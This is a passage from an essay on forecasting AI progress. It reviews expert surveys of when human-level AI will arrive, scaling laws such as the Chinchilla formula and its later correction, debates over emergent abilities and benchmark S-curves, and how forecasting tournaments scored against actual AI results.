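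Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted result, that experts' dates were similar to everyone else's, came from a spreadsheet error. Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, pointed out in 2016 that their database had no column recording who was an expert. They had used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, as opposed to a model or a trend, so experts who gave other reasons were counted as non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, but the claim continued to circulate. In a report on the 2023 survey described below, the news site Breezy Scroll says a 2012 study, apparently theirs, found experts no more accurate than the public. Even without the error, comparing dates could not have shown which group was more accurate, because human-level AI had not arrived.

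AI Impacts cleaned up the data and found that people trying to build AGI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. Published predictions were also about a decade earlier than the dates similar people gave in surveys. This is a good reason to use surveys, which also reach researchers who would never publish a date.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey conducted in 2012 and 2013 of people at conferences on AGI and on the philosophy of AI, members of a Greek AI association, and the hundred most cited authors in the field. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by some time between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. The survey defined HLMI as a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is much easier than doing every task better and more cheaply.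 People who attend a conference on AGI also probably take the prospect more seriously than most AI researchers do.

### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

Grace led AI Impacts' Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The team took experts' names from the author lists of leading AI publications. The first two rounds covered two machine learning conferences, and the later two covered five conferences and a journal.

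For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues found working email addresses for 18,459 authors. Their invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people worried about AI would have no special reason to accept. A $50 offer substantially increased replies in a pilot, so they extended it to everyone. They received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. Each person answered a random subset of the questions, which left 1,714 usable answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL.

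| Round | Respondents | Response rate | Even odds of HLMI by | Even odds of FAOL by | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The HLMI date given here for the 2022 survey is the one Grace (2022) first reported. The later paper by Grace and colleagues gives 2060. AI Impacts collected the last set of answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the team sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, then removed people it had invited by mistake.

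The forecast date for HLMI hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, so the expected wait shrank from 45 years to 37 mostly because time had passed. The wait then fell to 24 years in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and to 18 in 2024. The 2023 survey covered a wider range of publications, but this doesn't explain that year's drop, because researchers from the original two conferences gave answers similar to everyone else's. Over eight years the wait shrank by 27 years, rather than staying at about twenty as in the old pattern of AGI predictions, which suggests that respondents were reacting to something, though not necessarily by the right amount.

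### Asking for a year or for a probability

Half the respondents estimate how many years it will be until HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimate the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years, or of FAOL within 10, 20 and 50. A respondent with a settled view would describe the same probability distribution in either format.

The raw answers from 2023, which Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, sets out separately for each form, show that respondents did not:

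| Median answer in 2023 | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within the longest period offered | 50% (40 years) | 10% (50 years) |

Respondents asked for a year gave high-level machine intelligence even odds by 2043. Those asked for a probability gave it only a 30% chance by 2043, and even odds only by 2063. AI Impacts assigned the two forms of the question at random, so the groups should have held similar views, and the form of the question must account for most of the 20-year difference. The same effect appeared in 2016 and 2022.

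It isn't clear why the two forms of the question get different answers. Asking for the year when HLMI will be 90% likely implies that there is such a year, which may discourage people who doubt it from saying so. Asking about the next ten years may invite a low probability. The published date of 2047 combines answers to both forms, but there is no particular reason to think the truth lies between them.

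### From thousands of answers to one date

Grace and colleagues turn each person's three answers into a curve showing how the probability rises over time. They use the gamma distribution, which starts at the date of the survey and has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't match all three answers. In one of Adamczewski's examples, a respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. When he refitted the data with curves that match every answer exactly, the combined forecast hardly changed.

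The method of combining the curves matters much more. For each year, Grace and colleagues take the mean of all respondents' probabilities. If three people put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 5%, 10% and 90%, the mean is 35%, while the median is 10%. A few people who are confident that HLMI will arrive soon can therefore raise the mean a good deal in the early years. In the later years, people who expect HLMI to take centuries hold it down.

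Averaging the years would be worse, because Grace and colleagues entered "never" as 100 million years. The mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) was about 784,000 years.

Adamczewski prefers the median. He also pools the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, because he regards the two questions as versions of the same one. When he reran the original method, he got 2110 for FAOL rather than the published 2116.

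| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, median of probabilities | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The respondents also disagreed more than a single date can show. In the pooled analysis, a quarter of them gave less than a 1% chance of full automation by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%.

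Adamczewski is moderately confident that pooling is an improvement, but has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean. He pools partly because readers tend to remember one number and usually pick the earlier one. Of the 20 articles he checked that cited the 2023 survey, seven quoted a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of these gave only HLMI, and one gave both. Pooling prevents this selection, but the pooled date of 2073 is a compromise between two very different sets of answers, and it is hard to say whose opinion it represents.

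### Why jobs seem to take longer than tasks

In every round, the forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) have been more than fifty years apart. Some respondents may have been thinking of economic deployment, even though the FAOL question excludes it.

Curve fitting did not create the gap, which is already fifty years in the raw answers of people who named a year, but it does make the gap's size uncertain. Respondents who supplied probabilities for FAOL gave none for years after 2073, so the date of 2116 depends on extending their curves by more than forty years.

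The gap might also arise because only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Among respondents who supplied probabilities, the mean chance within 20 years was 35% for HLMI and 12% for FAOL. If fear of disruption were the whole explanation, these researchers would have to see at least a 65% chance of a catastrophe that stops AI progress within two decades (1 − 12/35 ≈ 0.65). A few may believe this, but it seems unlikely that the average respondent does.

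The questions about particular jobs that come before the FAOL question are a more likely cause. They leave respondents thinking of a job that is hard to automate, whereas respondents can answer the HLMI question about "every task" without picturing a particular one. In 2016, respondents also predicted that AI research would be automated decades after HLMI arrived, even though HLMI includes AI research. People seem to give later dates when they picture a real job, especially their own. AI Impacts could test this by asking some respondents about FAOL without first asking about particular jobs.

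Grace and colleagues also estimated a date indirectly, by asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. An area that had covered a third of the distance in ten years would need another twenty at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. But this figure is for a typical area, and HLMI cannot arrive until the slowest area reaches human-level performance.

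### How the 2016 milestone predictions turned out

In 2016, researchers also predicted when AI would manage narrower tasks, and some of those predictions can now be checked. Scott Alexander graded them in *Through a Glass Darkly* (Asterisk, 2023), warning that deciding exactly when AI first managed a task is hard and subjective. The examples below include some outcomes from after his article.

| Task | Even odds by | Outcome |
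|---|---|---|
| Sort unfamiliar objects into classes | mid-2020 | 2021 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | about 2020 | 2019, when the program Pluribus beat leading professionals |
| Handle telephone banking as well as a person | 2022 | not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | about 2022 | not by then |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2023 | not by mid-2023, in Alexander's judgment |
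| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | 2022, with ChatGPT |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | about 2050 | 2025 |

The predictions for games and image recognition were good. Those for laundry and telephone banking were too early, and those for essays and contest mathematics were too late, with the Putnam prediction off by 25 years. Averaging the errors would partly cancel them and make the researchers look more accurate than they were. The errors don't cancel in a forecast of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), because it can't arrive until machines can do every task. To predict when it will arrive, researchers would need to know which task machines will learn last, and in 2016 they considered mathematics much harder for machines than laundry.

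In the summer of 2022, respondents predicted that several tasks were still years away, but ChatGPT could do them a few months later. Grace and colleagues compared predictions for 18 tasks with those from 2016 and found that 15 had moved later. The survey method partly explains these errors. AI Impacts asked about every task, whether or not AI could already do it, and used curves that started on the day of the survey, so no milestone could be placed in the past. Other errors can't be explained this way. In 2023, respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it solved a long-standing mathematical problem, and those surveyed in 2024 also gave far too late a date for solving a major mathematical problem.

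### What a large sample can fix

Grace defends the survey in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, arguing that it is large, that its questions have stayed almost the same since 2016, and that her team tested them by having people think aloud while answering. She compares it with a larger survey by another group, published in 2025, which had a response rate of only 4%. Her team also looked up public information about samples of people who had and hadn't replied in 2023. Women, industry researchers and highly cited authors were less likely to respond, but the team found no sign that this had greatly distorted the results.

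Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive, so AGI enthusiasts can't have dominated the results, even though they might answer such surveys more often than other researchers. The figure also suggests that most respondents were making quick guesses about something they had not studied closely, and the whole survey took a median of about 16 minutes. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in 2016 the median answers for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of FAOL were 50, 100 and 200 years, which look more like rough impressions than calculations.

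Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI research, not in forecasting. About 200 of them gave at least one set of answers in which the probability that an event had happened fell as time passed, which is impossible. In 2023, neither citations nor years in the field made a significant difference to when respondents expected HLMI, though those who had taken their first degree in Asia expected it 11 years earlier than the others. If working on AI taught people when HLMI would come, the most experienced researchers would probably have given different dates from the newcomers. In LEAP, superforecasters answer the same questions, which partly addresses the lack of forecasting skill.

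Averaging many poor guesses can give a good estimate when people err in different directions, because their mistakes cancel, but it doesn't remove errors that push everyone the same way, such as those caused by the form of a question. Increasing the number of respondents from 738 to 2,778 roughly halved the random error in the average, but the answers to the two forms of the HLMI question were still 17 years apart. A larger sample measures researchers' opinions more precisely, but doesn't necessarily make their forecasts of HLMI more accurate.

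Grace accepts that there is little reason to think the forecasts highly reliable. Some critics say that even experts have no valid technical basis for predictions. She answers that governments act on guesses about AI whether or not anyone writes them down, because a decision to rush or regulate a technology depends on a guess about what it will do. She thinks the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of the official making the decision. That is a fair defence of asking researchers, but it supports using their answers as a broad range rather than planning around a single year such as 2042.

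Another problem is that the 2024 answers were already 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the website Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AGI in October 2026. About 22% said it already existed, and another 24% expected it within two years. The sample was small, and Cybernews defined AGI as matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, a much lower standard than HLMI, so the Cybernews answers can't show how far the expected date of HLMI has moved since 2024.

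The surveys may also be reaching fewer of the people who build the most advanced systems. Portfolio reports that staff at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented in the 2024 sample, because their employers now publish less in the venues from which AI Impacts recruits. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical than company staff about explosive growth in AI. If academics also predict later dates, the survey's dates are later than a representative sample would give. They would not necessarily be less accurate, because company researchers see systems before the public does but also have a financial and professional stake in rapid progress.

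## Scaling laws and what they made predictable, 2017 to 2024

While AI Impacts was surveying researchers' opinions, other researchers were measuring how much neural networks improve with more data, parameters and computing power. The formulas they fitted, called scaling laws, are accurate enough for a company to predict some results of a training run before paying for it. Researchers still had no theory of intelligence and no known path to AGI, but they could now calculate one narrow kind of performance from what went into a system, which sceptics had doubted was possible.

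### Error falls along a straight line

The broadest early measurements came from the Chinese company Baidu. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks for translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition on larger and larger portions of the same data. The experiments would have kept a single graphics chip busy for about 50 years. In all four fields, the error followed a power law:

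error = a × (number of training examples)^−b

Under a power law, each doubling of the data cuts the error by the same percentage, so the results form a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. For translation, the exponent b was about 0.128. Doubling the data therefore cut the error by about 8.5%, and halving the error would have taken about 225 times as much data.

Most earlier theory gave the exponent b a value of 0.5 or 1. At 0.5, quadrupling the data would halve the error. The measured values were between 0.07 and 0.35, and Hestness and colleagues could not explain them. According to *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), theorists later explained the power-law form, but not the plateau where the error stops falling. Hestness and colleagues also found that a better network design lowered the whole line without making it steeper. Forecasters could therefore estimate the benefit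 of more data without predicting the next invention, although an invention might still shift the line by an unknown amount.

Researchers at OpenAI then studied language models in detail. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a 14% chance would have a loss of about 1.97, and a better model a lower one.

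Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss fell as a power law with the number of parameters, the amount of data and the training compute, provided the other two were not limiting performance. Some of these trends held over a range of more than ten-million-fold. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%, and ten times the compute cut it by about 11%. The network's shape, such as how many layers it had, hardly mattered. Kaplan and colleagues compared these formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature without tracking individual molecules.

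By the same figures, a model with 25% more parameters should have a loss about 1.7% lower. AI researchers could now make the kind of calculation Evans said they could not, but they still had no way to measure how far they were from AGI.

The OpenAI team also calculated how to divide additional compute between model size and training data. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much data. Developers accordingly built very large models, such as GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher with 280 billion, and trained each on about 300 billion tokens.

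This advice was wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models at DeepMind and found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. Training adjusts a model in steps that shrink over time, and it works best when the schedule for shrinking them matches the length of the run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run, so short runs gave worse results than they could have, which distorted the estimate of how much data a model should get. Most of their models were also very small.

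DeepMind tested the new advice by training Chinchilla, which used about the same compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla got 67.5% right, over seven points more than Gopher. Both teams had found smooth power laws, so finding one did not guarantee that extending it would give the right answer.

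### The formula

Hoffmann and colleagues expressed the loss *L* of a model with *N* parameters, trained on *D* tokens, as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*E* is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because nobody can be certain how a sentence will continue. The next term is the penalty for a model of limited size, and the last is the penalty for limited training data. The paper gives E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

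L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

The same calculation shows what was wrong with Gopher:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Penalty for limited data | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

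Gopher's extra parameters saved it 0.03, but its shortage of data cost it 0.09.

Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the published constants did not fit DeepMind's own results. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the training runs from the position and color of each dot on a graph. DeepMind's reported margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs, but it had probably done fewer than 500. DeepMind's researchers confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding β to two decimal places had made the fit even worse.

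The corrected constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. For Chinchilla, they give a loss of 1.97 instead of 1.94, a negligible difference. They also fit DeepMind's advice of about 20 tokens per parameter better than the original constants, which implied about 70. The difference in predicted loss grows for larger models. For a model with 10 trillion parameters trained on 292 trillion tokens, the original constants give a loss of 1.74 and the corrected ones 1.84, just above the corrected minimum of 1.82.

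The Chinchilla method is still widely used, as *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) notes, but it remains weak at extrapolation. In tests reported by *Skaling* (2026), the formula's errors were roughly three to seven times larger for runs far outside the fitted range than for runs within it. A revised formula did better in most of these tests.

### From lower loss to particular abilities

Forecasting what a model will be able to do requires connecting its loss to its performance on tasks. An employer cannot tell from a loss of 1.94 whether a model can draft a contract. Kaplan and colleagues recognized this limitation, and compared their smooth curves to economic growth, which can be steady without revealing the technologies behind it.

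OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a very accurate forecast of the model's final loss, made shortly after training began, from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. OpenAI also managed to predict how well GPT-4 would do at one kind of task, writing short computer programs, from models that had used at most a thousandth of its compute. It registered the programming predictions before training finished.

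The coding forecast depended on the choice of measure. For each problem, OpenAI estimated the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts that produced a working program, and averaged the logarithms of these rates. A small model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and a larger one that solves it ten times in 1,000 would both usually fail on a single attempt, but the difference between them is easy to see on a logarithmic scale. Improvement on this measure followed a power law.

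The method works only on problems that even the small models sometimes solve, so OpenAI left out the 15 hardest. It divided the rest into six groups by difficulty and predicted GPT-4's performance well on most of them, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. OpenAI chose which forecasts to publish, so the published ones show that such predictions can succeed but not how often they do. It published no forecast for the simulated bar exam, on which GPT-3.5, its previous model, scored in the bottom 10% of test takers and GPT-4 scored around the top 10%.

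Simple extrapolation would also give wrong predictions for some tasks. In one, called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible, regardless of whether it turned out well. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

A year before GPT-4, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) argued that some abilities could not be forecast from smaller models. It called an ability emergent if it was absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication until they reached 13 billion parameters, when their scores rose sharply. The scores of Google's LaMDA models rose sharply at 68 billion parameters.

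The most instructive case in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022) is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than guessing on the standard version of the test, and its developers suspected that the cause was the network's design or the way they had trained it. Google's PaLM later did better than chance with much the same design and about eight times the training compute. The problem had been GPT-3's size, which even the people who knew the model best did not recognize in 2020.

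Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that many of the jumps come from how researchers keep score. If a sum has a five-digit answer and the marker accepts only a perfect one, the model must get every digit right. Assuming that the digits are independent, its chance of doing so is the chance of getting one digit right, raised to the fifth power:

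| Chance of getting one digit right | Chance of getting all five right |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 98% | 90% |

The left-hand column rises steadily, but someone who sees only the right-hand column might conclude that the model suddenly learned to add. A model with a true success rate of 0.2% will also usually score zero on a test of 100 questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models many more sums, even the small models did better than chance. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the jump disappeared. They also found that over 92% of the abilities others had labeled emergent in BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

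This explains many of the jumps but doesn't make them easy to forecast. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports Wei's reply that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. An accountant, for example, can't use a sum with only four of its five digits correct. In the same article, the computer scientist Tianshi Li objects that Schaeffer and colleagues do not explain how to predict which measures will jump, or when. Wei and colleagues had noticed that loss improved before accuracy on six of the emergent tasks, but they could not use this to predict when accuracy would rise.

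A smoother measure does not always remove the jump either. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that on two sets of exam questions, one of them MMLU, performance began to improve once a model's training loss fell below a certain level, even under the Brier score. Knowing such a threshold beforehand would be very useful to forecasters, but they find it only when someone trains a model that passes it.

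Multiple-choice tests pose a further difficulty, which *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces to the probability that a model assigns to wrong options. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right option from 10% to 20%, but also raises that of a wrong option from 8% to 25%. Its answer then changes from right to wrong. A forecaster would therefore have to predict the probabilities of both the right and wrong options.

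Average scores across many tasks are easier to predict than scores on single tasks. David Owen tested this in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) by extrapolating scores to models with ten times the compute. His predictions were off by an average of about 6 percentage points for a combined set of hard BIG-bench tasks and about 18 for individual tasks. More recent work tries to fit scaling laws directly to task scores. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) accounts for the context a model receives, and *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) covers tests in which models write their own answers instead of choosing from a list.

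### Why benchmark scores follow an S-curve

Even when a model's ability improves at a constant rate, its score on a benchmark usually does not. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a standard formula from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between the model's ability θ and the question's difficulty *b*. In its simplest form,

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

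If all the questions are equally hard and ability rises by one unit a year, the scores are:

| Year | θ − b | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | – |
| 1 | −3 | 5% | 3 |
| 2 | −2 | 12% | 7 |
| 3 | −1 | 27% | 15 |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 23 |
| 5 | 1 | 73% | 23 |
| 6 | 2 | 88% | 15 |
| 7 | 3 | 95% | 7 |

These scores follow an S-shaped curve over time. Extending the first year's 3-point gain in a straight line gives 17% for year 5, but the score that year is 73%.

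A better way to measure progress is by the odds, the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Going from 2% to 4% slightly more than doubles the odds, and so does going from 10% to 20%. In the table's units, these steps are 0.71 and 0.81. Going from 10% to 12% adds the same two percentage points as going from 2% to 4%, but it is a step of only 0.20. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, says his forecasts in early 2025 were too slow partly because he didn't appreciate this.

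The S-curve helps a forecaster once the scores have started to move. If scores were 2%, 5% and 12% in successive years, she can make a reasonable guess at the next few. But a score of 0% could fall anywhere on the long, flat early part of the curve, so she cannot tell whether the rise will begin next year or in ten years. Real benchmarks also mix easy and hard questions, which stretches the curve, and the hardest questions can delay the last few points for a long time.

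### The scaling hypothesis

Some people concluded that the scaling laws showed the path to AGI that sceptics said was missing. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the writer Gwern Branwen, is the best-known statement of this view. The strong version of the hypothesis holds that once researchers have a network design that works at any size, they only need to train larger networks, and more sophisticated behavior will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on the training data. A model can lower its loss at first by learning spelling and grammar, but the remaining improvements should require something more like understanding, because the model has to follow the reasoning to predict the last line of a proof or the end of a detective story.

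Kaplan and colleagues expected that larger language models would "continue to perform better" and suggested that big models might matter more than big data, but did not say that this would lead to AGI. Under the stronger claim that scaling would lead to AGI, its date depends on money and computer chips, which is roughly how Cotra treated it, but nobody knows how low a model's loss would have to go to reach AGI.

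A trend can end, as the growth of the iPod's storage did. Kaplan and colleagues expected theirs to end because no model can predict text perfectly, and they put the breaking point at very roughly a trillion parameters. The compute needed to follow the trend also rises steeply. The model mentioned above, with 10 trillion parameters and 292 trillion tokens, would need about 1.75 × 10²⁸ FLOP by one of DeepMind's estimates, some 30,000 times Chinchilla's training compute. With the corrected constants, that would reduce the loss from 1.97 to 1.84, less than 7%. Training it would also require nearly all public human-written text, which Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 at about 300 trillion tokens.

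A believer in scaling can answer that progress should be measured by the distance to the floor of 1.82, and that distance would shrink by more than four-fifths. Kaplan and colleagues similarly argued that near the floor, even a small improvement in loss might mean a large improvement in ability. The formula can't show which description is better, because it has no term for ability.

Developers found other things to scale before they reached the floor. From late 2024 they put much more effort into letting models reason at length before answering and into reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Todd argued in March 2025 that both methods, along with larger training runs and better software for running models as agents, would keep producing gains through 2028. By October 2026 he judged that all of them were still working.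 His claim is broader than the original hypothesis, and no single formula like Chinchilla's supports it.

### Faster progress after 2024

No single benchmark can track progress for long, because models eventually get nearly everything right. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index that addresses this by combining nearly 40 benchmarks. The index works backwards from the S-curve that relates ability to scores, using the scores to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty. A model ranks higher if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it. The index can therefore compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

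Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score on this index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. GPT-4 Turbo scored about 128 in April 2024. The older trend would have led to a best score of about 144 by April 2026, but Epoch AI gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released that month, a score of about 162. The older trend would not have reached that level until 2028.

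Model size alone does not seem to explain the change. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model when it was released in February 2025, scored 138. OpenAI's o1, which was trained to reason at length, had scored 143 two months earlier. Since September 2024 the best reasoning models have gained about 14 points a year on the index, compared with 6 for models without such training. A forecaster who knew the Chinchilla formula exactly would still have missed this, because the formula describes the loss from predicting text and has no term for reinforcement learning or time spent reasoning.

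Todd recalls that in early 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster pace would last or fall back to the earlier trend. He often set his forecasts halfway between the two, and they were too slow because the faster pace continued.

To check whether the acceleration was real, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results and compared how well each predicted later ones. It did this for the index and three other measures: the length of tasks models can complete, a set of mathematics tests, and a programming benchmark called WeirdML. Progress had sped up on all but WeirdML, which allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to the rest gave the best predictions, but several curves that keep getting steeper did nearly as well. The choice between them makes little difference to forecasts over six months, the main period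 Epoch AI tested, but a very large difference over ten years.

The size of the acceleration also depends on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the index resembles IQ, in that the statistical model determines what counts as an equal step. There is no independent reason to think that a rise from 130 to 140 is as large an improvement as one from 150 to 160. It also suggests that the speed-up might partly reflect how people build benchmarks, since they choose questions with current models in mind. That could affect several measures at once, so their agreement is weaker evidence of acceleration than it seems, though the gains on the individual tests are still real.

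Most of the evidence for the acceleration comes from mathematics and programming. Developers have worked hardest on these subjects, partly because a computer can check the answers, which makes reinforcement learning much easier. Nobody can check a business strategy or a new scientific theory so quickly. Someone who applies the post-2024 rate to all cognitive work is therefore assuming that developers will also find a way to train models on tasks that are slow to check.

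## How forecasts of AI progress have scored, 2021 to 2026

The faster pace after 2024 surprised most people who had made numerical forecasts of AI progress. Since 2021, several organizations have collected such forecasts on questions with fixed deadlines and compared them with the results. The questions that have come due concern benchmarks, company revenue, mathematics and similar topics rather than AGI itself, but they are the best available evidence on whether anyone can forecast AI progress.

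### Two benchmarks in 2021

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which forecasters at the prediction company Hypermind estimated the best score a model would reach by June 2022 on two benchmarks, MMLU and MATH. MMLU is the multiple-choice test on which Chinchilla later beat Gopher. MATH consists of contest problems for the best American high-school students, and a model has to work out each answer instead of choosing it from a list.

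| Benchmark | Best score before the contest | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | about 7% | about 13% | 50% |

According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog Cotra contributes to, the forecasters had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would score above 20% on MATH. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress than the forecasters had, and he had the impression that most of his colleagues would have predicted slower progress still.

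"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" reported that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and concluded that substantial progress would take better methods as well as larger models. This was largely right. The model that scored 50%, Google's Minerva, was a version of PaLM with extra training on mathematical text. It wrote out a solution to each problem many times and gave the answer it reached most often. But anyone who expected slow progress because new methods were needed was also guessing how long researchers would take to find them, which turned out to be about 18 months.

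Steinhardt tried again in mid-2022, making his own forecasts for July 2023. Both results were well within the range he expected, with MATH at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution and MMLU at the 66th. Two good forecasts don't prove much, but they suggest that a forecaster can learn from a recent large error.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which later set up LEAP, ran a much larger exercise called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) over four months of 2022. It included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Participants worked in teams and wrote down their reasons, and the organizers gave prizes for reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*).

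Outcomes are now known for 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to results that AI systems later achieved. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages.

| What happened | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by AI experts |
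|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Any one of these four results could be bad luck for the forecasters. The results aren't independent, because the same general improvement in language models raised all four, so the forecasters may have made a single mistake about the pace of AI that affected every forecast. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen (0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023), and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. However closely the results are related, the chance of all four can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, which the superforecasters put at 2.3%.

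Although the experts did better on AI, the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. This seems to be partly because the superforecasters generally expected less change, which hurt them on AI but helped them on climate technology, where progress fell short of most forecasts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. It is therefore hard to tell how much of a group's accuracy on a subject came from knowledge of it and how much from a general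 optimism or caution about new technology that happened to be right.

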